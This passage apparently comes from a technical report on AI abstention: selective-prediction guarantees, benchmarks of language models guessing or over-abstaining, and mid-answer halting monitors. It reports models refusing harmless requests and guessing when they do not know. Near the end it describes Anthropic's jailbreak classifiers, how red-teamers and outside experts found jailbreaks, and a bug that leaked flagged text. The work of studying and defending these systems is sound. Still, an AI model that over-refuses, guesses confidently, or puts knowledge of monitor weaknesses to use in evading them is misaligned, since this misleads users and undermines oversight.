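Σ (n choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′,

where j runs from 0 to k. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k errors if the true error rate is b. The search tries about log₂ m thresholds, so δ′ is δ divided by that number.

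Suppose the hospital tests just one threshold, with δ = 0.05, and finds 30 errors among 600 answers. The observed error rate is 5 percent, but the upper limit is about 6.7 percent, so the hospital can't yet guarantee a rate of at most 5 percent. Even with no errors, it would need at least 59 answers to support that guarantee.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with δ set to 0.001. Without abstention, their network got about 6.5 percent wrong.

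| Target error rate | Error rate on new photographs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 90% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |

The guarantee applies to the error rate among answered cases, not to any particular answer. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) also defines the probability of success over the random draw of the calibration set, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that misses the target error rate.

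Conformal methods offer another kind of guarantee: they return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose the hospital wants that probability to be 90 percent and has 99 labeled questions. For each question, it records the probability the model assigned to the correct dose, then uses the tenth-lowest of these values as a cutoff. For a new question, it keeps every dose whose probability is at least the cutoff. If exactly one dose remains, the system gives it, and otherwise it abstains.

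The 90 percent guarantee covers all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only half of the questions, up to 20 percent of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. An operator who cares about selective accuracy therefore needs a method that controls it directly.

### When new questions differ from the calibration set

Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof requires every case to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Conformal methods need a slightly weaker condition, that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely.

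Some changes do little damage. If the hospital starts receiving 800 hard questions and 200 easy ones, but the model's confidence still separates them, selective accuracy stays at 95 percent. Coverage drops to 20 percent, and the pharmacist will notice the extra referrals.

The dangerous change is one where the same confidence no longer implies the same accuracy. Suppose the hospital calibrates the model on adults, and 95 percent of its high-confidence answers are right. A new children's ward then sends questions that the model answers just as confidently but gets right only 70 percent of the time, because it leaves out the ceiling. Coverage doesn't change, so the hospital can't detect the problem from the referral rate.

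Moon found a loss of this kind with language models. Moon used labeled questions to recalibrate P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct. When the labels came from the test questions themselves, a threshold on this score clearly beat a prompt that offered "I abstain" as a possible reply at a required confidence of 50 percent, but its advantage was uncertain at 75 percent. When Moon calibrated the score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on PopQA, whose questions ranged from well-known to obscure subjects, the threshold did worse than the prompt at 75 percent.

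As with disguised errors, a pharmacist would have to check a random sample of the answers the system gives, since the referred cases don't contain these errors.

### Gains on average, losses for a group

A threshold can fail for some people even when overall selective accuracy improves. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text, using tasks on which models were known to rely on misleading clues. In the X-ray task, for example, a model had to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with chest tubes. A model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still be undiagnosed.

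Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases. On MultiNLI, where a model judges how two sentences are related, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 65 to 75 percent when the model answered only half the cases. But accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77 to 95 percent, so the gap between them widened from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the model identified hair color in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model answered fewer cases. For that group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. Results for the other three datasets were mixed.

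Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the confidence score when the answer is right and minus the score when it is wrong. A threshold of 1 withholds every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. They prove that when a group's margins follow a bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy for a group that starts above 50 percent and decreases it for one that starts below.

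Suppose the hospital's model answers yes-or-no questions about whether a dose is too high, and 90 percent of the questions concern adults. The margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0.5 for adults and −0.5 for children. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 1, at which the model answers about 38 percent of each group's questions.

| Patients | Accuracy without abstention | Selective accuracy with abstention |
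|---|---|---|
| Adults | 69% | 82% |
| Children | 31% | 18% |
| All | 65% | 76% |

Abstention doesn't create any wrong answers here. For every 100 questions about children, wrong answers fall from 69 to 31, but right answers fall from 31 to 7. A nurse who knows that the system answers only when confident may trust its answers more, although they are now less reliable for children. The improvement in the hospital's overall figure hides this failure. A stricter threshold for children would lower selective accuracy for them even further, so the hospital would do better to refer all questions about children.

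Jones and colleagues showed that abstention can fail to improve accuracy for some groups, but not how often this happens, because they chose tasks with known misleading clues. They also found a partial remedy. When they trained models to do well on the worst-served group, abstention improved accuracy for every group. This training requires group labels and changes the weights, so an operator can't add it at run time.

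Later work has raised related concerns about who gets an answer. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention reduced errors but didn't make outcomes more balanced across demographic groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a model's uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. If so, the model will refer people in those groups more often, and whether that harms them depends on what happens after the referral. A careful pharmacist might serve them better than the model, but a long queue could leave them worse off.

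*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that low confidence is a poor reason to abstain on small groups, because a model may be uncertain about them only because it has little data on them. Its method instead uses evidence from the larger groups they belong to, and abstains only when the data rule out every consistent prediction. That would reduce referrals for small groups, but evidence from a larger group can also mislead. For example, a model that relied on adult doses to answer questions about children could easily miss the maximum dose for a child.

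## How well language models withhold the right answers

The threshold rule needs a confidence score and a program to apply it. A nurse who types a question into an ordinary chatbot has neither, so the nurse will see a doubtful answer unless the model declines to give it. Language models do this unreliably. They answer many questions that have no answer and guess at facts they haven't learned, but they also decline some questions they could have answered correctly.

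### Questions without an answer

Suppose the nurse asks for the dose but forgets to give the child's weight. Any number would be a guess, so the model should ask for the weight instead. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They then made three more from well-known mathematics and science tests by deleting the background to a problem and leaving only its final question. The questions fall into six groups:

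- **Unknown answer:** nobody has an agreed answer.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue.
- **Stale information:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** the background lacks a necessary fact, such as the child's weight.
- **Underspecified intent:** it isn't clear what the user is asking for.

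The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Another language model judged the replies, and its verdicts were 88 percent accurate on a sample that people had labeled. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so Kirichenko and colleagues also included answerable questions and measured the share of abstentions that were appropriate, which was generally high. However, they counted caveats and partial answers as abstentions, so a hedged dose such as "250 mg, but check the child's weight" might score as one.

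Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better. Average recall was almost the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the chat models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help most, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. In the dosing example, that would mean assuming a weight and calculating from it.

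This result comes from only two models, but another comparison supports it. The developers of Tülu 3 released copies from successive stages of its training. Recall rose on most kinds of question as the model learned to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. It then fell when the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such a clear-cut reward pushes a model toward definite answers.

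When researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning after 512 to 4,096 tokens, longer reasoning produced more right answers, but the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained stayed level or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Stopping a model early mostly lowers accuracy, but it may also prevent some answers to unanswerable questions. An operator who tunes a stopping rule only on answerable questions would miss this benefit.

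The reasoning traces expressed doubt more often than the final answers did. A monitoring program could withhold answers when a trace expresses doubt, but it would also withhold more good answers, especially from models like s1.1, which its developers trained to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. A simpler remedy was a prompt that described when the model should abstain. This raised recall without making the model abstain much more often on answerable questions.

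Some later models do better when they have an explicit way to abstain. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, gave six models 78 tax cases that lacked a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income. They told each model to return an empty value if it couldn't determine the tax. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 92 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 85 percent, but Qwen3.7-Plus did so in only 27 percent. Qwen often returned a tax of zero instead, which a payment system would accept like any other number. Yet it was right on 93 percent of the complete cases, so skill at solving problems is a poor guide to whether a model will abstain when one can't be solved.

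### How often deployed models guess

A question can also have a known answer that the model doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The firm, which tests models independently of their developers, reports a "hallucination rate":

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

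The denominator contains every question that the model didn't answer correctly, so the rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. The firm published these figures in October and November 2026:

| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

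Effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The settings differ between companies, so small differences in the table would mean little, but the differences here are large.

A rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. If a is the share of all questions answered correctly and h is the guessing rate, wrong answers make up h(1 − a) of all questions. The firm's net score subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones:

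net score = a − h(1 − a).

Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 out of 100 and a guessing rate of 50 percent, so its accuracy is a = (0.48 + 0.50) / 1.50 ≈ 0.65. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 65 right and 17 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, would get about 59 right and 5 wrong.

Which model is better depends on what happens to the questions it doesn't answer. Carbon gives fewer right answers than Opus and abstains on about twice as many questions. If a wrong answer is worth nothing, Carbon does better when abstaining is worth more than about 0.35 of a right answer. If nobody else can answer the remaining questions, Opus does better.

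A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had a rate of 1 percent, one of the lowest that Artificial Analysis has listed. Argon, whose rate is 4 percent, answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. It isn't among the three models with the highest net scores, the lowest of which is 46, and with so low a guessing rate, a net score of 46 or less means an accuracy below 50 percent.

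A model with high accuracy can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. In the first version of the test, from November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 53 percent, but guessed on 88 percent of the questions it didn't get right (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). Developers can lower this rate without giving up right answers. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it fell from 92 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. The rate was later 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions in October, so guessing may not have increased.

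Models may guess so much partly because of the right-or-wrong scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticize. Artificial Analysis (2025) adds that such scoring gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions a 10 percent weight in the firm's overall ranking of models, and avoiding guesses a 5 percent weight. A developer who wants a high rank therefore has some reason to reduce guessing, but more reason to raise accuracy.

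### When an "unknown" option changes the answer

Models can also abstain too much. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion that was either true or false. With only those two options, the models were right 79 percent of the time on average. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5 percent of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell the most, from 62 to 23 percent on one of the two datasets. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points.

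When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a meaningless option, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

The researchers then removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66 percent right, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Yet when the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, at least 94.6 percent of the responses gave the reason that the problem was unanswerable. Ling and colleagues conclude that models learn to imitate the surface pattern of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty.

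Their figures seem to support a milder conclusion. With the extra option, the models answered 65.5 percent of the problems and got 59.5 percent of all problems right, so about 91 percent of the answers they gave were correct. Selective accuracy rose for all three models on both datasets, so the models mostly withheld answers to problems they found harder. Their 66 percent accuracy on the withheld problems is also not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it knew only about a third of the answers it withheld.

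The extra option therefore seems to have made the models more cautious without making their abstentions arbitrary. That is still a problem for operators, because a small change in the prompt moved the threshold by an amount nobody chose. If abstaining earns no credit, an answer that is 66 percent likely to be right is worth giving when the penalty for an error is 1, but not when it is 3. The effect was also weaker in larger models and on easier problems, so the strongest current models may show less of it.

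### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to decide when to abstain instead of relying on an outside threshold. TruthRL, for example, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This training changes the model's weights, so it is an alternative to intervening at run time.

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with thresholds on the untrained model, setting both to answer the same share of questions. Training can change the answers as well as the abstentions, so the full version of their formula has an extra term:

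error rate among answered questions = (e − (1 − c)g) / c − (corrected − spoiled) / answered.

As before, e is the original error rate, c is coverage and g is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. The last term counts the wrong answers that training corrected, minus the right answers it made wrong.

The results are averages over three models and three collections of factual questions. With a simple confidence score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, 59.5 percent of the withheld answers would have been wrong. With semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, the figure was 84.6 percent. TruthRL's figure was 84.3 percent, so it was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, a net gain of about 5 percent of the questions it answered.

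In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed training a model only for accuracy and then applying an outside threshold. The table compares this approach with three methods of abstention training. Each row gives the average percentage of wrong answers at the coverage of that row's method. The thresholds use a probe as the confidence score.

| Method | Trained to abstain | Threshold on the original model | Trained for accuracy, then threshold |
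|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

An operator can add a threshold to the original model without changing its weights, and this did better than two of the three trained methods. Adding accuracy training reduced errors further, but the advantage over TruthRL was small and depended on the model. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, the error rate was on average 5 points lower than TruthRL's for Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, but slightly higher for the other two models.

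The clearer benefit of an outside threshold is that it can be changed without retraining the model. A hospital could use one threshold during the day and another at night. With TruthRL, it would have to retrain the model, and even that might not help, because changing the reward for abstaining moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals. A probe still worked well, but only after the researchers refitted it to the trained model. An operator who updates a model but keeps the old probe could lose much of the benefit. The experiments cover only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answering short factual questions.

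### A separate check for contradictions

A model can also miss a problem while working out an answer and then notice it when someone asks directly. Sadowski and Chudziak tested this with the same six models and 108 self-contradictory tax cases. One case states that a couple files both jointly and separately in the same year. The four models that did best on complete cases abstained on at most 15 percent of the contradictory ones. In 63 to 76 percent, they gave the answer that would have been right without the added contradiction.

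The researchers then added a check in these steps:

1. The model calculates the tax or returns an empty value.
2. In a separate call, the same model reads the same case but doesn't calculate anything. It labels the facts as sound, missing something or contradictory.
3. If the label is "contradiction", a program discards the calculated tax and the system abstains. Any other label leaves the answer unchanged.

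The table gives the percentage of contradictory cases on which each system abstained, and the accuracy it lost on the 91 complete cases.

| Model | Abstained without check | Abstained with check | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2 | 77.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8 | 77.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4 | 70.7 | 0.0 |
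| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2 | 78.4 | 0.0 |

With the check, the systems withheld an answer in 70 to 83 percent of all contradictory cases. Of the contradictory cases that each model had answered without the check, the check caught between 62 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 83 percent (Kimi K2.5). Claude lost no correct answers to the check, but this was partly luck. The check wrongly flagged 4.4 percent of Claude's complete cases, all of which Claude had already got wrong. Under these instructions, Claude solved only 18 percent of the complete cases and GPT-5.2 only 30 percent.

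Asking the model to solve each case again was much less effective. Abstaining whenever three attempts disagreed would have caught only 11 to 35 percent of the contradictions. Most of the models ran at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so more varied attempts might have caught more.

The check returned "missing" on 80 percent of complete cases, usually because the description left out details that a strict reader could want, such as the taxpayer's age. The trigger for abstaining had to be narrow, since a program that abstained whenever the check reported a problem would have withheld most of the good answers. The check wrongly returned "contradiction" on only 2.5 percent of complete cases.

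Even a low rate of withholding sound cases could matter if contradictions are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real cases contain a contradiction. At the average rates in the experiment, the check would withhold about 38 of them, along with about 24 sound cases. That may be worthwhile if an accountant can clear the sound cases quickly.

With the four stronger models, the check caught at least 94 percent of conflicts about filing status but only 30 to 59 percent of those about dependents. Some of the conflicts about dependents aren't strict contradictions, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependent. The same model also does both jobs, so it may overlook the same conflict twice.

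### After the system abstains

These experiments on abstention don't show whether anyone found the right answer after the model withheld its own. A fallback, such as asking a person, improves accuracy only if it is right more often than the model would have been on the withheld cases. In the experiment by Ling and colleagues, the model would have been right on about 66 percent of those cases, and a person who guessed would do worse. Even an expert needs to find out which statement is true when a tax case contains a contradiction.

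The system therefore needs to pass its reason for abstaining to the fallback. When GPT-5 mini checked the couple's tax case, it named the two conflicting statements, which would give an accountant a specific question to ask. If the system returned only an empty value, the accountant would have just the original file to work from.

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, used such reasons in the e-commerce company Shopify's assistant for merchants. A large model there coordinates smaller specialized ones. The researchers trained two of the smaller models to return a reason when they couldn't handle a request:

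- The request is ambiguous.
- It lacks necessary information.
- It needs a function that the model doesn't have.
- It belongs with another model.

The coordinator can then ask the merchant a question, send the request elsewhere or use another fallback. The share of responses that passed the researchers' tests rose from 68.5 to 78.9 percent.

This score counts a correct abstention as a pass, and 476 of the 4,000 test requests, or 11.9 percent, called for one. The smaller models could therefore have gained all 10.4 points by abstaining better, without solving any more requests. To find out whether merchants benefited, an evaluator would have to follow each abstention until the merchant got a correct answer or gave up.

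When the fallback is a person, what the screen shows could also affect the result. Suppose the system withholds a dose of 300 mg and refers the case to a pharmacist. Showing the withheld dose might save time if it is right, but might draw the pharmacist toward the wrong dose if it isn't. Hiding it avoids that risk but gives the pharmacist less information. A hospital could compare the two by randomly choosing which referrals include the model's dose, then measuring the pharmacists' errors and delays in each group. It would also learn how accurate its pharmacists are on the referred cases, which it needs to know to choose a threshold for withholding answers.

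## Halting an answer partway through

A system can monitor an answer as the model writes it, halt the model if the answer seems likely to be bad, and pass the case to a fallback. Unlike stopping a reasoning trace early, halting leaves the user without an answer from the model. Operators use it to cut off harmful text before the user has all of it, and to save the computation needed to finish answers that will probably be wrong. A system that checks only finished answers has to generate every wrong answer in full.

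### The value of an unfinished answer

Davidov and colleagues treat halting as a choice the system makes at every token. Let V be the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and the text so far. As in the threshold rule for finished answers, finishing is worth V on average and halting is worth r, the value of the fallback. The system halts as soon as V falls below r.

Suppose r is 0.5 in the dosing case. V might start at 0.7 before the model writes anything, then drop to 0.1 when the model writes that no maximum dose applies to children. The system would then halt and call the pharmacist. V depends on where the answer is likely to end up, so a trace that currently favors 300 mg can still have a high V if the model usually goes on to check the maximum dose.

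Nobody knows V exactly, so Davidov and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small network with about 10,000 parameters that reads the model's last layer of activations. To train it, they had the model finish many answers and labeled every token of each answer with the final result, right or wrong, so nobody had to judge the intermediate steps. If 70 of 100 attempts with similar activations end in a right answer, the probe's average error is smallest when it predicts 0.7. Training the probe took 10 to 40 hours, but using it adds almost no computation to running the model.

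### Why the rule can't do worse than finishing every answer

If the system knows V exactly, halting can't lower the average value of its results. To see why, imagine that the model writes every answer twice with the same random choices, once with the rule and once without it. The two texts are identical until the rule halts one of them. If it never does, the results are the same. If it does, the halted attempt earns r, while the other attempt would earn V on average, which is less than r. So

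gain from halting = average of (r − V at the moment of halting),

where attempts that run to the end count as zero. No term in this average is negative, so the gain can't be either, and it is positive if the rule ever halts anything. The results are also worth at least r on average, because the system continues only while finishing is worth at least as much as the fallback.

The guarantee doesn't cover individual answers. Suppose r is 0.5 and the system halts 100 attempts at V = 0.4. Finishing them would have given 40 right answers, while the fallback is worth 50. Halting gains 10 overall but loses those 40 right answers.

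The gain from each halt can also be small. V was still at least r one token earlier, so the shortfall can't exceed the drop caused by a single token. If no token changes V by more than 0.05, each halt after the first token gains at most 0.05. Larger gains come from sudden drops in V, or from questions where V is already far below r before the model starts.

### Answers that would have recovered

Some of the halted answers would have recovered if generation had continued. V already includes that chance, so recoveries don't affect the comparison with finishing every answer, but they do matter in a comparison with a system that waits longer before halting.

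Suppose the model has multiplied the dose by the weight and has a 40 percent chance of recalling the ceiling in its next sentence. V is 0.4 and r is 0.5, so the rule halts and earns 0.5. A system that waited one more sentence would continue to a right answer worth 1 if the ceiling appeared, which happens in 40 percent of cases, and would otherwise halt and earn 0.5. Its average would be 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

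Davidov and colleagues call the missing 0.2 the expected recovery surplus. It compares their rule with a system that checks only once, at a later token. Each attempt that their rule has already halted by that token contributes V − r if its V would have risen above r by then, and every other attempt contributes zero. The surplus is the average over all attempts, here 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They prove that their rule can't do worse than the single check by more than this surplus. If no attempt recovers, or if the single check happens before the model writes anything, the surplus is zero and their rule is at least as good.

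They also prove that their rule is the best one for a model that always chooses the best available continuation. Real models don't, so some waiting could improve on the rule. Waiting also uses more tokens, which this calculation doesn't count.

### Results with one answer in ten

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Phi-3-mini and a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Some baselines also used a probe, while others asked the model whether it could answer or trained it to abstain. Each baseline decided only once whether to abstain, either before the model started writing or after a fixed number of tokens. The table gives selective accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when each system abstained on 90 percent of the problems.

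| Model | Answers everything | Best baseline, before writing | Best baseline, after 100 tokens | Can halt at any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

These are large improvements in selective accuracy, but the system answers only a tenth of the problems. Out of 1,000 problems, Qwen2.5 would get 430 right and 570 wrong without halting. With halting, it gets 91 right and 9 wrong, and sends the other 900 to the fallback. This avoids 561 wrong answers but loses 339 right ones. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, halting beats answering everything only when the fallback averages more than about 0.38 per problem. The threshold is only about 0.11 for Phi-3, which has far fewer right answers to lose.

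The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the models already got 87 and 88 percent right. Abstaining on a tenth of the problems raised selective accuracy to 92 percent. A probe trained on one set of problems worked well on the other, so it had apparently learned more than patterns specific to a single benchmark.

Davidov and colleagues showed that monitoring an answer throughout is better than deciding once near the beginning. They did not compare their method with a probe that reads the finished answer, so their results do not show that it is more accurate than deciding at the end. Its clear advantage over a final check is that it saves computation. On average, the system halted in the first half of the answer, and at 90 percent abstention it halted before 15 percent of the answer was complete.

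### When the probe is wrong

The proof no longer holds once an estimate replaces V. Suppose r is 0.5. If an answer's true value is 0.7 and the probe estimates it at 0.4, the system halts and loses 0.2 on average.

Errors that don't change the ranking of attempts do no harm if the operator only wants to abstain on a fixed share of questions. Davidov and colleagues set the threshold on half of their test problems and applied it to the other half. The share of halted answers was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

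They then added random noise to the estimates. When the noise was as large as the normal spread of the lowest estimates across attempts, selective accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 1 to 2 percent. Doubling the noise reduced it by 7 to 9 percent. OlympiadBench was more sensitive to noise, but at every noise level they tried, halting still did better than answering every question.

Random noise is a mild test, because a deployed probe's errors are likely to follow a pattern. For example, a probe trained on adult doses might give a high value to every calculation that ignores the maximum dose for a child, so the system would never halt those answers. The original estimates also weren't fully calibrated, so Davidov and colleagues had to correct them before comparing the value of different methods.

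### Cutting off harmful text

The same rule can halt harmful text if V is the probability that the finished text will be harmless. Davidov and colleagues had Qwen2.5 complete 500 sentence openings from a standard toxicity test, and replaced each halted sentence with a fixed refusal. When they halted 30 percent of the sentences, another language model classified none of the rest as toxic. The best baseline had to withhold 60 percent to achieve the same result. Because only about 350 sentences were left, the true rate of toxic text could still be almost 1 percent.

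Halting is less reliable when the user can read the text as the model writes it. Suppose a nurse has read "Give 300 mg, but never more than" when the system halts the answer. The nurse has a wrong dose without the correction that was about to follow. An operator who counts this case as withheld hides the failure.

Anthropic has built classifiers to halt answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content and had language models generate training examples from them. One classifier checks the user's request. Another monitors the answer as the model writes it and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, the program stops sending text.

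In automated tests with new jailbreaks, the model refused more than 95 percent of attempts with classifiers and 14 percent without them. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks by people paid to find weaknesses, but it also refused many more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues found that a software error in that trial let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. A stopping mechanism therefore needs to be tested separately from the accuracy of its trigger.

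### A cheaper two-stage monitor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation needed by using two stages. A probe reads the model's activations throughout every answer. If its score is high enough, a second classifier reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to halt. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of requests to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all requests for refusal.

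Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe differently from the one that estimates V. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one becomes harmful, a probe that predicts how conversations end should give the shared opening a score of about 0.5. Acting on that score could cut off many harmless answers. They therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could treat the opening as harmless and raise its score later. They also averaged scores over neighboring tokens, to keep one odd token from ending an answer.

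Harmful text may still appear before the classifier's score rises. In one test on stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if the model had already written something harmful. They acknowledge that this method may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

The researchers also had people attack four versions of the system. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

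| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds far less computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1 percent of what it takes to run one of its large models. The improvement in protection is less certain because the counts of serious weaknesses are small. If the final system had been as weak as the first one in the table, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time.

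The size of the fall in refusals also depends on which earlier system is used for comparison. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 percent of requests with the 2025 system to 0.05 percent. But the newer version of that design in the table refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the drop came before the probe. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so 0.05 percent is an upper limit on false refusals.

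No attacker in the final trial found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a subject. However, experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A program can also redirect an unsafe answer instead of halting it. In *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) insert a hidden sentence announcing a correction into the model's text, then let the model continue. In simulated jailbreaks of a Llama model, unsafe answers fell from 55.4 to 25 percent, while each token took about a third longer to generate. In a version of the model without safety training, they fell only from 82.7 to 72.3 percent. Unlike halting, redirection relies on the model's tendency to refuse.

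### What the user gets instead

A system that halts an answer needs a fallback, and Anthropic now often uses a less capable model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Outside attackers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one, and Anthropic said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the model was later unavailable for a time because Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity protections.

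The first version of the trigger was so broad that the question "What is protein?" brought in the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Dual-use requests in fields such as virology still went to another model.

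A fallback answer can be worse than the one it replaces. On a test of agent tasks, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8 percent on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6 percent on those diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, but the diverted tasks may also have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

Users can allow for this only if they know about the switch. Anthropic first planned to lower the quality of some answers about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. After strong criticism, it dropped the plan within days and chose a visible switch to the weaker model. Under the original plan, a user could have mistaken a deliberately poor answer for Fable 5's best attempt.

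When an answer is halted partway through, the application also has to handle the unfinished text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard it if the request ends in a refusal. If another model takes over while the answer is being displayed, the earlier text stays on the screen and the new model continues from it. If the application waits for a complete response, the new model starts again without seeing the unfinished text. If too many requests reach the fallback model at once, it can run out of capacity, and the user gets the refusal instead.

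### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Agents are models that act through tools, such as programs that edit files or place orders. Discarding an agent's text doesn't undo its actions. Suppose a hospital agent has to replace a child's prescription. If it cancels the old order and reaches its step limit before placing the new one, the child is left with no prescription, even though the limit worked as designed.

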